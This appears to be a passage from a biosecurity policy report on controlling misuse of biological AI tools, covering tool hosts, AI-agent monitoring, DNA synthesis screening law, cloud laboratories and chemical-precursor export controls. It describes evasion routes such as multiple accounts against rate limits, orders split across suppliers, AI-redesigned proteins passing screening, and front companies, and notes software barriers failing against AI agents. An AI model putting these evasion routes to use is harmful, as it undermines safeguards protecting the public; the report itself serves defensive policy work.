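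### Hosts that run the tools

A scientist using Neurosnap or Tamarind Bio can run biological tools through a simple interface without installing them. Carter and Butchello point out that companies didn't build these platforms to reduce biosecurity risk, though the platforms' access controls may partly serve that purpose. Galaxy, a platform popular with academic biologists, checks users' affiliations before they can use its programming notebooks.

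A host of this kind can confirm a user's email address, and perhaps their employer, at registration. If the user later asks it to redesign a protein, the host can compare the submitted sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins before running the job. As in the banking scheme, a match would be a reason to ask about the user's purpose, not to refuse outright. The host can also screen the result, since a harmless-looking input may lead to a worrying design, and log the request so staff can follow up later. Some of the experts Carter and Butchello consulted suggested involving the police in serious cases.

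A host also knows how a tool is normally used. If scientists mostly use a general protein tool for industrial enzymes, a request for designs related to a high-risk pathogen stands out. The host also needs to monitor customers who train a hosted tool further on their own data, because this training could restore knowledge that the developer deliberately left out.

Rate limits slow down anyone who needs many designs, but they depend on a registration system that stops one person from opening many accounts. If a host allows each account 50 designs a day, a user who wants 5,000 needs 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts. High volume is also weak evidence of bad intent, because drug companies may generate thousands of candidates for one project. It therefore makes more sense to respond to high volume with extra checks than with a refusal.

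Carter and Butchello describe what such hosts could do but don't report that any company they name screens for pathogens. Commercial hosts may hesitate to screen requests or keep logs, because both expose customers' unpublished designs. Automatic screening, with staff looking only at flagged requests, would limit this exposure but not eliminate it.

Cloud providers know much less about their customers' work. A customer can run an open-weight model on a rented machine without the provider examining the sequences. The bill for running a small tool wouldn't attract attention either.

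### CEPI's planned platform

Building these checks into a new platform is easier than imposing them on existing customers. CEPI, the vaccine funder, plans to include them in its Pandemic Preparedness Engine from the start. The intended users include scientists, public health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world, and the platform will have its own AI agents to plan and carry out work.

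Carter and Olsen treat tiered access as the foundation for several other protections. CEPI plans a federated data system, in which data can stay with the organisations that hold them instead of moving to a central store. It would assess the risks of the data and models it includes and add suitable safeguards. A separate AI agent could monitor the whole system and flag possible misuse. RAND is helping CEPI work out how someone might misuse the platform and which protections matter most.

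People who need the full range of data and tools will sign legal agreements and work closely with CEPI or its partners. CEPI will therefore know them much better than a commercial host knows someone who signed up online. CEPI would also run the agents and tools on one platform, so it could follow a project from beginning to end.

Because this concentrates sensitive tools and datasets in one place, an intruder could reach many of them at once. The supervising agent is still only an idea, and CEPI expects the details of all these protections to change. They would be hardest to apply in an outbreak, when scientists CEPI had never dealt with might need access within days.

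### BioFirewall's screening of designs

A host that wants to screen designs also needs screening software. Three researchers at the Vellore Institute of Technology in India published an early example, the open-source program *BioFirewall*, in August 2026. It checks an AI agent's plans for editing the human genome, such as gene therapies, before anyone carries them out.

The program allows a plan, refuses it or sends it to a person for review. It checks the edit's type and size, what DNA it would insert and where in the genome, and whether children could inherit the change. Each decision comes with a digitally signed record. A DNA supplier can't make most of these checks, because an order for a sequence doesn't show where the customer will insert it. The insertion site can greatly affect safety. Some early gene therapies caused leukaemia by activating genes near the inserted DNA.

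These are mostly dangers to patients. BioFirewall leaves screening for pathogen sequences to DNA suppliers, so a platform hosting virus design tools would have to write new rules for it. The researchers also tested it on safe stand-ins for hazardous sequences. One classifier caught 72% of the toxin stand-ins, with a wide 95% interval of 43% to 89%, and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of harmless sequences. The released program uses a simpler method and isn't connected to that classifier, so a platform that installed BioFirewall today could not assume it would get the same result.

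The program refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If those plans were independent of one another, this would put the rate of wrongful refusals below about 1%. However, they came from only three templates, and if each template counts as one test, the rate could be as high as 63%.

BioFirewall also checks for projects that a user has split across several requests, and it detected the kinds of splitting that its makers had designed it to find. But it relies on the plan it receives being trustworthy, and it doesn't protect the earlier step that turns a user's request into that plan. It also has no control over the host's settings or what a laboratory does afterwards. In real use, its signatures and logs would need to be secured independently, and its makers haven't tested a working installation against intruders.

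### Agents that use many tools

The difficulty of using biological AI tools has been an accidental safeguard. A user has to choose the right tool, prepare the data, write scripts and interpret the output. In its July brief, the Frontier Model Forum explains how an AI agent can help with each step and cites a RAND evaluation in which agents could already select and operate several tools at a basic level. The Forum also warns that agents might help people rebuild restricted tools from published research. That would weaken any control that depends on withholding a particular tool.

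Agents also divide a project among more hosts. Suppose an agent predicts a protein's structure on one platform, downloads a design tool from Hugging Face, runs it on a rented computer and ranks the results on another platform. Each host sees only its own step, which looks like an ordinary request. The company that runs the agent can see all the steps and may know what the user originally asked for.

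This puts developers of general models in the best position to notice misuse. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that these developers can't monitor every biological tool, but says they can monitor how their own agents use such tools. Its brief recommends separate monitoring for agents that covers the tools they call, the code they run and the data they open, and suggests additional authorisation and human review for riskier projects. These are preliminary ideas from an association of the companies concerned, and the brief gives no figures on how well the measures work.

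*Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that software barriers built into the tools did not reliably keep out today's AI agents, so hosts cannot rely on them. Hosts would probably do better to link every account to a verified person who is responsible for whatever uses it, human or software. If an agent runs on an open-weight model on the user's own computer, no developer can monitor it, and each host still sees only its own part of the project.

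### Copies and laxer hosts

Removing files from a platform can achieve little once people want to keep them, as an episode outside biology shows. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised to save these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Civitai had given the original uploaders a short time before deletion, and the archiving sped up after the announcement.

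A host that finds a dangerous biological model should restrict it before discussing it with the owner, because a late removal would hardly stop a capable group that had already saved the files. Late removal still makes a model harder to find and cuts off casual users, who may not know where to look for a copy.

Stricter hosts may also lose customers. If one tool platform asks for identification and a video call while another asks only for an email address, impatient scientists and people with something to hide will prefer the second. The strict host then pays for vetting and loses business, with little reduction in overall risk. A host can offset this by offering things that a lax competitor lacks, such as free computing, well-maintained tools or data that nobody else has. CEPI may be able to do this, but a commercial platform that runs the same open models as its competitors has much less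 to offer.

### What the law requires

Giving all hosts the same legal duties would reduce that disadvantage, but existing laws mostly concern other harms. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosts to provide a way to report illegal content and to give reasons when they remove something. But a biological model can be risky without being illegal, and a report under that law doesn't oblige the host to remove a legal model. Since December 2024, Australia has had online safety standards that cover platforms distributing AI models. These standards address material such as child abuse and terrorism, and ConductAtlas labels Hugging Face's requirement to reduce those risks before uploading as applying to Australian users. The United States has a detailed federal procedure for copyright complaints to hosts, but no comparable one for dangerous biological models.

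The Commerce Department made the main US proposal on cloud computing in January 2024. It would require US providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal rested on two presidential orders, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the one behind the reporting requirement. The department had issued no final rule by mid-2025. Unless it has done so since, the proposal places no duty on cloud providers.

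Even if finalized, the rule would help only a little with biological tools. The identity checks would apply to foreign customers, so a US resident could still rent a computer without them. The proposed reports concerned large models that could assist cyberattacks, so running a small protein model would not trigger one. The rule would mainly help after an incident, when investigators who had a rented machine's address could find out who had paid for it.

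## DNA synthesis companies and remote laboratories

Developers and hosts lose control of a biological AI tool once people have their own copies. But the tool's output is only a file, and somebody has to turn it into DNA before it can affect anything alive. Most laboratories buy their DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can refuse a dangerous request whichever tool the customer used, even if nobody vetted the customer earlier.

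This is why many proposals about AI and biology focus on DNA synthesis. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names safeguards on AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis as the two critical choke points. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes a public appeal of 3 June for compulsory screening and record-keeping. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

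The burden of screening falls mainly on DNA companies, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out, so asking for a screening rule was an easy decision for the AI companies that signed. But many DNA companies want the rule too.

### What happens to an order

Take the small company from the first section, which wants a protein that attaches to tumour cells. It uploads the DNA sequences for its best candidates to a supplier's website. A supplier that screens then does roughly the following:

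1. Software compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether the institution exists and does this kind of work.
3. If the software finds a match, a member of staff examines it and asks what the customer intends to do with the DNA.
4. The supplier fills the order or refuses it. If the order still looks suspicious, it reports the customer to the authorities.

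The tumour company would probably get its DNA without human review. Many orders from a vaccine laboratory that studies a dangerous virus would trigger a match, but a reviewer who knew the laboratory could clear most of them quickly. Many matches are also unimportant, because pathogens share a lot of ordinary genes with harmless relatives. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) explains that the 2024 US framework allowed for this by letting suppliers exempt sequences that technically counted as sequences of concern but posed no known risk.

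The 2024 framework asked suppliers to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA) in an order, so that the software would detect a dangerous sequence inside a long, otherwise harmless order. Checking shorter stretches catches smaller dangerous pieces but produces more false alarms, because unrelated organisms are more likely to share a short stretch by chance.

In Gammack's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA supplier says that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. A competitor that doesn't screen may win the order.

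### How much of the market screens

Much of the industry screens orders voluntarily. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol, which they updated in 2017. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, the protocol covers sequence and customer screening, record-keeping, and when to report an order to the authorities. Gammack calls the system useful but largely an honour system, because members have only promised one another to comply.

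Since at least 2017, the consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This is the industry's own figure, and because it measures capacity, a few very large members could account for most of it while many small companies remain outside the consortium. A buyer trying to avoid screening would need only one of those companies to sell without it.

The share of companies that screen may be much lower. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of the philanthropy Sentinel Bio. One is for more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or desktop synthesis machines to screen both orders and customers, which suggests that the industry has not yet reached that level.

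Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), an advocacy group's leaflet, quotes Emily Leproust, chief executive of the supplier Twist Bioscience, as saying that the vast majority of DNA companies are good actors but some are not. Twist screens orders and competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in saying so, though she may still be right. Later sections discuss how much protection remains when screening coverage is incomplete.

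Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax. This is hard to combine with certification. If researchers have to buy from approved suppliers, they need a list of them, and anyone who sees the list can work out which suppliers aren't on it. Certification is probably still worth having, since an attacker can't be sure that an uncertified company doesn't screen.

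### The law in November 2026

No US law requires DNA companies in general to screen. The government has instead relied on voluntary guidance, issued in 2010 and revised in 2023, and on conditions attached to research money. On 29 April 2024 the White House published its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which told researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy DNA and synthesis machines only from companies that followed it. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024), a company could qualify largely by stating that it complied, either on a public website or to its customer and the funding agency.

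On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. The replacement came 15 months after its deadline, and until then it was unclear which rules applied. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) says the order cancelled the earlier requirements and left the way forward uncertain. Yet on 2 October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) still warned suppliers that a stricter part of the 2024 framework would take effect on 13 October, without the guidance they needed to apply it.

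The White House finally issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to do four things:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
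- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The biggest change from 2024 is that NIST will check compliance, testing suppliers and their software by posing as an attacker. It will also write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects this to create a huge amount of work for university biosafety officers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang [王], 2026), a Chinese report that relays coverage from *Science*.

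The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it applies only where federal money is involved. A privately funded laboratory, a company or an individual can still buy from any supplier. A supplier with both kinds of customer may screen everyone to avoid running two systems, but a supplier with only private customers gains nothing by joining. NIST's work under the policy also depends on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. CSIS had already objected that the administration was proposing to cut NIST's budget while relying on its expertise.

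Congress could close the gap in coverage. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers. Suppliers would undergo audits, with fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The bill had not advanced by April, and in mid-November it was still pending, along with a House bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which opens in January 2027. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the text, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends.

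| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2024 | Replaced on 5 November 2026 | Nobody now |
| US national policy of 2026 | Issued, in full force from October 2027 | Federally funded researchers, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Pending in Congress | Nobody yet |
| EU Biotech Act | A proposal, first debated by ministers in June 2026 | Nobody yet |
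| UK screening guidance | Published and voluntary | Nobody |

The European Commission presented its Biotech Act in December 2025. Most of it concerns the competitiveness of the health biotechnology industry (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), but it also covers products that people could misuse. The text published by the Council of the EU gives synthetic DNA from dangerous pathogens as an example, and describes differing or missing national screening rules as a problem. In June 2026 health ministers agreed a position on a companion directive about genetically modified micro-organisms, but only held a first debate on the Biotech Act itself, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

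The UK relies on advice, set out in *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which addresses laboratories as well as the companies that supply them. Including laboratories is sensible because those that insist on suppliers that screen give other suppliers a reason to start screening, but a buyer with bad intentions will ignore the advice.

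American rules could have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to US customers, even without a treaty. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, makes a similar case and adds that a universal rule would protect responsible American companies from being undercut. The incentive to keep US customers should work well for suppliers that sell a lot to the United States, but much less well for those whose customers are all local. ChinaTalk reports that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and calls for putting screening on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI. That figure is a share of companies, not sales, so it doesn't show how many of them depend on American buyers.

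### Split orders and machines that print DNA

Even if every supplier screened its orders, a customer could split an order among several of them, as in RAND's example in the first section. Each supplier would see only its own part, which might look harmless. Esvelt thinks the new US policy's 50-nucleotide minimum makes this problem worse because it leaves shorter pieces unscreened.

Suppliers could detect orders split among them by comparing what customers buy, but customers' sequences are often trade secrets. S. 3741 would therefore require companies to support detection that preserves privacy. In principle, suppliers could send scrambled versions of their orders to a shared system that finds related pieces without revealing the sequences to anyone. If the pieces could form a worrying sequence, the system would alert the suppliers, who could then ask the customer about it. The system would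 miss orders placed with suppliers that didn't take part, and it would raise some false alarms, because two laboratories in the same field may innocently order neighbouring parts of one gene.

Desktop (or benchtop) synthesisers let laboratories make DNA themselves instead of ordering it from a supplier. Laboratories want them because they save days of waiting and keep unpublished work private. After the sale, however, no company has to check each sequence, so sequences may go unscreened unless the machine screens them.

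The 2024 framework covered the sale of DNA synthesis machines and said manufacturers should build screening into them. Under the 2026 policy, a new machine must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, and it may run offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified. An offline machine's database gets out of date, and nobody outside can see what the machine makes. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* mentions a possible remedy from a start-up, Radical Numerics, which says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. NIST would be a suitable body to test that claim.

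The rules apply only to newly sold machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that the many synthesisers already in laboratories could still be misused. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it. Manufacturers may want to sell replacements, but a laboratory with a working machine has little reason to swap it for one that can block some requests. Gronvall also warns that DNA can be altered in many ways without making it from scratch, and screening cannot prevent this. She supports screening as one tool among many and would put more money into vaccines and preparing hospitals.

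### The Microsoft study and its restricted data

DNA suppliers' screening software has mostly checked whether an order resembles something on a list of known hazards. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned versions of hazardous proteins got past this software. The team worked entirely on computers and didn't show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies had written and distributed fixes before the paper appeared, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

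After the update, the software caught about 97% of the designs that the team considered most likely to keep their original function. It caught a smaller share of the other designs, which the figure excludes. The team had good reason to focus on the plausible designs, because a toxin that no longer works is harmless. But it had to predict which designs were plausible, and nobody has made the proteins to check those predictions.

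The 97% figure also applies only to suppliers that screen orders and have installed the software update. Hindustan Times argues that somebody has to pay for regular updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers use them. It suggests that India could sell this maintenance as an affordable service to laboratories at home and across the Global South. The new US policy assigns the checking to NIST, which would at least make it harder for suppliers to hide that their screening is out of date.

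Publishing the full results would have shown other people how to repeat them. Microsoft therefore arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, to control access to the sensitive data and code. IBBIS divides the material into tiers according to how much harm it could do. Researchers apply by giving their name, affiliation and intended use, and biosecurity experts review each request. Approved users must sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms before they receive any material. IBBIS can release material more widely if it stops being hazardous.

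This arrangement applies the managed access that NTI recommends for tools to a scientific paper. As with tools, approved users could pass on their copies. Sceptics also need permission to check the 97% figure. The arrangement is still much better than the usual alternatives of publishing everything or telling nobody. Screening companies needed the details to repair their software, and IBBIS can easily identify such applicants.

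### Screening by function, and design records

The update improved the search for altered versions of known proteins, but it doesn't solve the problem of a design with no dangerous relative on any list. CSIS counts only 63 regulated pathogens and toxins on the main US list, and about 150 items when those under export control are included. In 2025, CSIS judged that designing a wholly new dangerous organism was considerably beyond the most advanced AI systems. Researchers have since used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, so the margin may be smaller now.

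CSIS proposes that software also predict what a sequence does. A supplier could then sort orders into tiers. It might ship a sequence at once if its function is plainly harmless, ask for more information if the function is uncertain, and do a full review if the function is hazardous. CSIS thinks this could reduce the burden on suppliers as well as improve security. Suppliers would no longer need to pay much attention to harmless genes from listed pathogens, and they would closely review harmful sequences from unlisted organisms.

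According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the US government had already planned to extend its 2024 framework on 13 October 2026 to sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they didn't come from a regulated organism. Suppliers didn't get the promised guidance in time, and the new policy arrived three weeks later. NIST now has to decide which functions count.

That will be hard, because biologists can't yet reliably tell what an unfamiliar protein does from its sequence alone, and many functions are dangerous only in combination. A gene-therapy company, for example, may want a protein that helps a virus enter cells. If the software flags doubtful cases, suppliers will have to question many honest customers, much as Anthropic's classifier blocked ordinary biologists. NIST also needs examples of hazardous functions to test the software, and someone has to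 keep them secure.

Under the proposal from Berke, Kilian and colleagues described earlier, customers would attach a design record to their orders, giving reviewers a signed history of how AI tools had produced a sequence. If the tumour company's order triggered an unexpected match, the record could show that a general protein tool had produced the design in a series of steps aimed at a cancer target, and the reviewer could settle the matter in minutes.

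A missing record would mean very little at present, because hardly anyone has one. If suppliers treated orders without a record as suspicious, they would penalise scientists who design sequences by hand, use older software or run open-weight models on their own computers. Records would therefore be most useful at first for helping honest customers get through review faster. NTI does not mention a requirement for records among the duties in the new US policy.

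### Laboratories that run experiments for remote customers

A customer who gets past the DNA supplier's checks still has to do the laboratory work, and most novices in the trial described in the first section failed at that stage. Some companies will do laboratory work for customers in remote laboratories, often called cloud laboratories. Customers send instructions over the internet, robots and staff carry them out, and the company sends back data or samples.

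In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a US biotechnology company with automated laboratories, showed that an AI model could order experiments from a laboratory as a customer would. They connected GPT-5 to a Ginkgo laboratory and asked it to lower the cost of making a standard test protein outside living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, the laboratory made and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost had fallen from $698 to $422 per gram, or about 40%.

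The project showed that someone can run a large series of experiments without being able to carry out any of them by hand. However, people still had to keep the laboratory running, and the cost covers only the ingredients of the reaction, not the robots or the staff. The task also suited a machine unusually well, since it involved one harmless protein and a measurement that robots can repeat thousands of times, whereas growing a virus is a different kind of work.

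Novices lack reliable instructions as well as hands-on skill. SecureBio and RAND examined the transcripts of the 2025 laboratory trial and found that the language models had often given wrong advice, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire. A remote laboratory would carry out a plan even if it was bad. But better models will give fewer wrong instructions, so a capable model and a remote laboratory together could help a novice considerably more than either would alone.

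A remote laboratory is in a good position to notice misuse because it may see the materials, the method and the results, while a DNA supplier sees one sequence and the host of an AI tool sees one design.

| What the laboratory has | What it can check | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's account and contract | Identity, employer and stated purpose | A borrowed account, or an insider with a good reason |
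| The instructions | Which organisms and materials the work involves, and on what scale | The purpose of a routine step that many projects share |
| The DNA and samples | Whether they are what the customer says they are | Material whose function nobody can predict |
| The results | Whether the work has drifted from the declared project | What the customer does with the results elsewhere |

An average round of the OpenAI project contained about 6,000 mixtures, too many for anyone to review individually. The practical method is to approve the project once, including the protein and the list of permitted ingredients, and have software reject anything outside those limits. A person would then review only requests to change the limits. Most laboratories already need software to check whether their robots can carry out an instruction, and a safety check could be added at that step.

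A laboratory can also limit who receives physical samples. Many customers want only measurements, and data alone gives them no biological material to misuse. The laboratory could send data to anyone who passed a basic identity check and require checks closer to NTI's strictest before it shipped a sample. This would cause little inconvenience to customers such as the tumour company, which at this stage mainly needs to know which of its proteins bind.

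Remote laboratories also make it harder for DNA suppliers to know whom they are supplying. If a laboratory orders DNA for its customers, the supplier checks the laboratory, which is probably a well-known company with an excellent record, but may not know who designed the sequence. Unless the supplier asks who the end user is, checking that person is left entirely to the laboratory. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* presents voluntary US guidance on customer checks and records of later transfers, but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

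None of the measures in the table above specifically requires a remote laboratory to vet its customers or review their experiments, but other rules apply to parts of the work. A US laboratory that handles a pathogen on the federal list must register with the Select Agent Program, and one that receives federal life sciences funding must buy its DNA from certified suppliers. A privately funded laboratory that works with unlisted material can set its own standards or have none.

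The pending Senate bill would probably leave that gap open. BillTrack50 summarises its "covered providers" as those that make and sell synthetic DNA or RNA, or that produce and distribute the equipment for making it. A remote laboratory that also sold DNA would be covered, but one that bought its DNA and only ran experiments apparently would not. Congress could extend the definition to companies that run biological experiments for outside customers. It would need to exempt routine services such as medical testing, or thousands of ordinary laboratories would have to comply for almost no gain in security.

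## Licences and checks on chemical weapon precursors

For decades, companies that make or export the main precursors of chemical weapons have had to report what they produce, admit inspectors and apply for export licences by law, whereas DNA companies that screen their orders mostly do so voluntarily. The civilian chemical industry has grown very large under these rules, so they are an attractive model for AI tools, which, like the precursors, are useful to many people and dangerous in the hands of a few.

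### The Convention's three schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. It bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and 193 states belong to it, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban covers every toxic chemical and precursor, listed or not, unless the holder has a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and keeps a type and quantity that fit that purpose. In February 2026 five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from a toxin that is on none of the Convention's lists. The OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its origin, as he recounts in his *Opening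 Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

Inspectors need something more definite to look for, so the Convention also sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules.

| Schedule | What it contains | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals developed as weapons, or closely related to them, with little or no civilian use | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medical or protective purposes |
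| 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors that industry uses in modest quantities | Plants declare their activity above a threshold between 1 kg and 1 tonne a year, and may not export to states outside the Convention |
| 3 | Toxic chemicals and precursors that industry makes in large quantities | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and a state outside the Convention must certify the end use before it can import |

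Companies report to their own government, which sends the declarations to the OPCW. Governments also declare imports and exports of these chemicals, so the OPCW can compare the exporting country's figures with the importing country's. Inspectors visit some plants, check the equipment and records against the declaration, and can take samples.

In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries. Only 70 were at facilities declared for scheduled chemicals. The other 130 were at plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, because some of those plants could switch to making scheduled ones. The OPCW plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports restoring the number to 241. But the director-general warned in March that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions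 in several countries could prevent the OPCW from completing the 2026 plan.

Visits to declared sites can't reveal what a government has left out. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but by March 2026 the OPCW had raised 26 issues with its declarations and resolved only seven. More than 100 locations may have played some part in the programme. In January an OPCW team arrived at a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them a month earlier and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Any member of the Convention can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

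### The Australia Group and the catch-all rule

The Convention's schedules list no equipment, and it leaves most decisions about exports to its members. The Australia Group, an informal forum of 42 countries and the European Union, agrees on control lists that cover precursors, production equipment, pathogens, toxins and related technology. The lists have no legal force of their own. Each participant applies them through its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence (Brockmann and Héau, 2025, *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*). China and Russia do not belong to the group.

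A rule from the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), shows how the lists change. In July 2022, the Australia Group added four marine toxins, which new methods had made easier to isolate and purify. It also removed another toxin because medical researchers now used it so widely that the burden of the controls outweighed their benefit. The US version took effect about six months later. A list of AI tools would need additions and removals much more often, since a leading model can become ordinary within a year.

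No list can name every useful item, so many countries also have a catch-all rule. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows that the buyer wants the item for a chemical weapon, or if its government says so. In the EU, an exporter that learns of such a purpose must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The US definition of knowledge includes awareness that such a purpose is highly probable, so a company can't escape the rule by ignoring obvious warning signs.

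The catch-all rule can stop a particular sale of an ordinary pump or solvent without restricting all such sales, but it works only if somebody suspects the buyer. An exporter that receives a plausible order and hears nothing from its government can legally ship an unlisted item.

### An order for twenty tonnes

Suppose a European company receives an order for 20 tonnes of a listed precursor from a foreign manufacturer of plastics additives. The company first checks the chemical against the control list, which is fairly easy for a pure chemical and harder for a mixture or a piece of equipment. Brockmann and Héau report that smaller exporters often struggle to tell whether they qualify for a general licence, which covers many low-risk shipments at once, so they apply for individual licences and add to the authorities' workload.

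The buyer then signs an end-user statement, giving the chemical's intended use and promising not to use it in weapons. The buyer usually also promises not to resell it without permission. The exporter sends the statement to the licensing authority with details of the shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that the paperwork for a US application takes about half an hour, though getting an answer takes much longer.

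Officials check the buyer, the shipping agents and the bank against intelligence reports and lists of restricted parties. They also consider whether the quantity makes sense. If the order is for 20 tonnes but the factory could use only five a year, they will ask what the other 15 are for. The buyer may have a good answer, such as a new production line, and can support it with building permits or contracts.

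The authority can approve the export, approve a smaller quantity, attach conditions or refuse. When an Australia Group member refuses, it tells the other members, which have agreed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. In the first section's example of ten companies, a buyer's chances fell sharply once the other nine learned of the first refusal. Australia Group governments share refusals in the same way, though a buyer can still try a country outside the group.

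If the authority grants the licence, customs officers can check that the shipment matches it. Officials may later visit the factory and ask to see the drums of the chemical or the records of what the factory made with it. US exporters must keep records for five years, which helps investigators if the chemical turns up somewhere else.

A dishonest buyer can exploit this process in several ways. Brockmann and Héau describe front companies with respectable paperwork, shipments through free ports where goods are harder to trace, and certificates altered to remove the clause forbidding re-export. Many authorities still accept paper documents. The two researchers suggest that a licensing authority could keep certificates on a shared digital ledger, which would make later changes visible. The ledger would not stop a buyer from registering under a false identity. A similar system that Maersk and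 IBM ran for shipping companies failed for lack of support.

### Iraq's suppliers in the 1980s

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran for much of their war in the 1980s, and later against Kurdish civilians inside Iraq. It bought many of the materials through ordinary trade, often in the name of a state pesticide enterprise. Much of that trade needed no licence when it began.

In 1984 a United Nations investigation confirmed the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq War, and several governments put export controls on particular chemicals. Their lists differed, so Iraq's buyers could look for a country that didn't control the chemical they wanted. Australia proposed that exporting countries harmonise their rules, and in June 1985 15 governments and the European Commission met in Brussels as what became the Australia Group.

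Shared lists closed the gaps between governments' controls but did not stop traders who hid the destination. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, kept supplying Iraq until 1988. He sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of a precursor, some of it from American and Japanese producers, and sent the shipments through other countries. A court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005.

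Iraq also responded by trying to make more of its precursors at home. It had money, engineers and time, so the controls could slow its programme and make it more expensive but could hardly end it. It is difficult to say how much they slowed it, because nobody can observe the programme Iraq would have had without them.

### Aum Shinrikyo and sales within one country

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands. The group bought most of its chemicals from Japanese suppliers through companies it had set up for the purpose. Because the goods never left Japan, export controls did not apply, and the suppliers had no foreign destination to make them question the orders.

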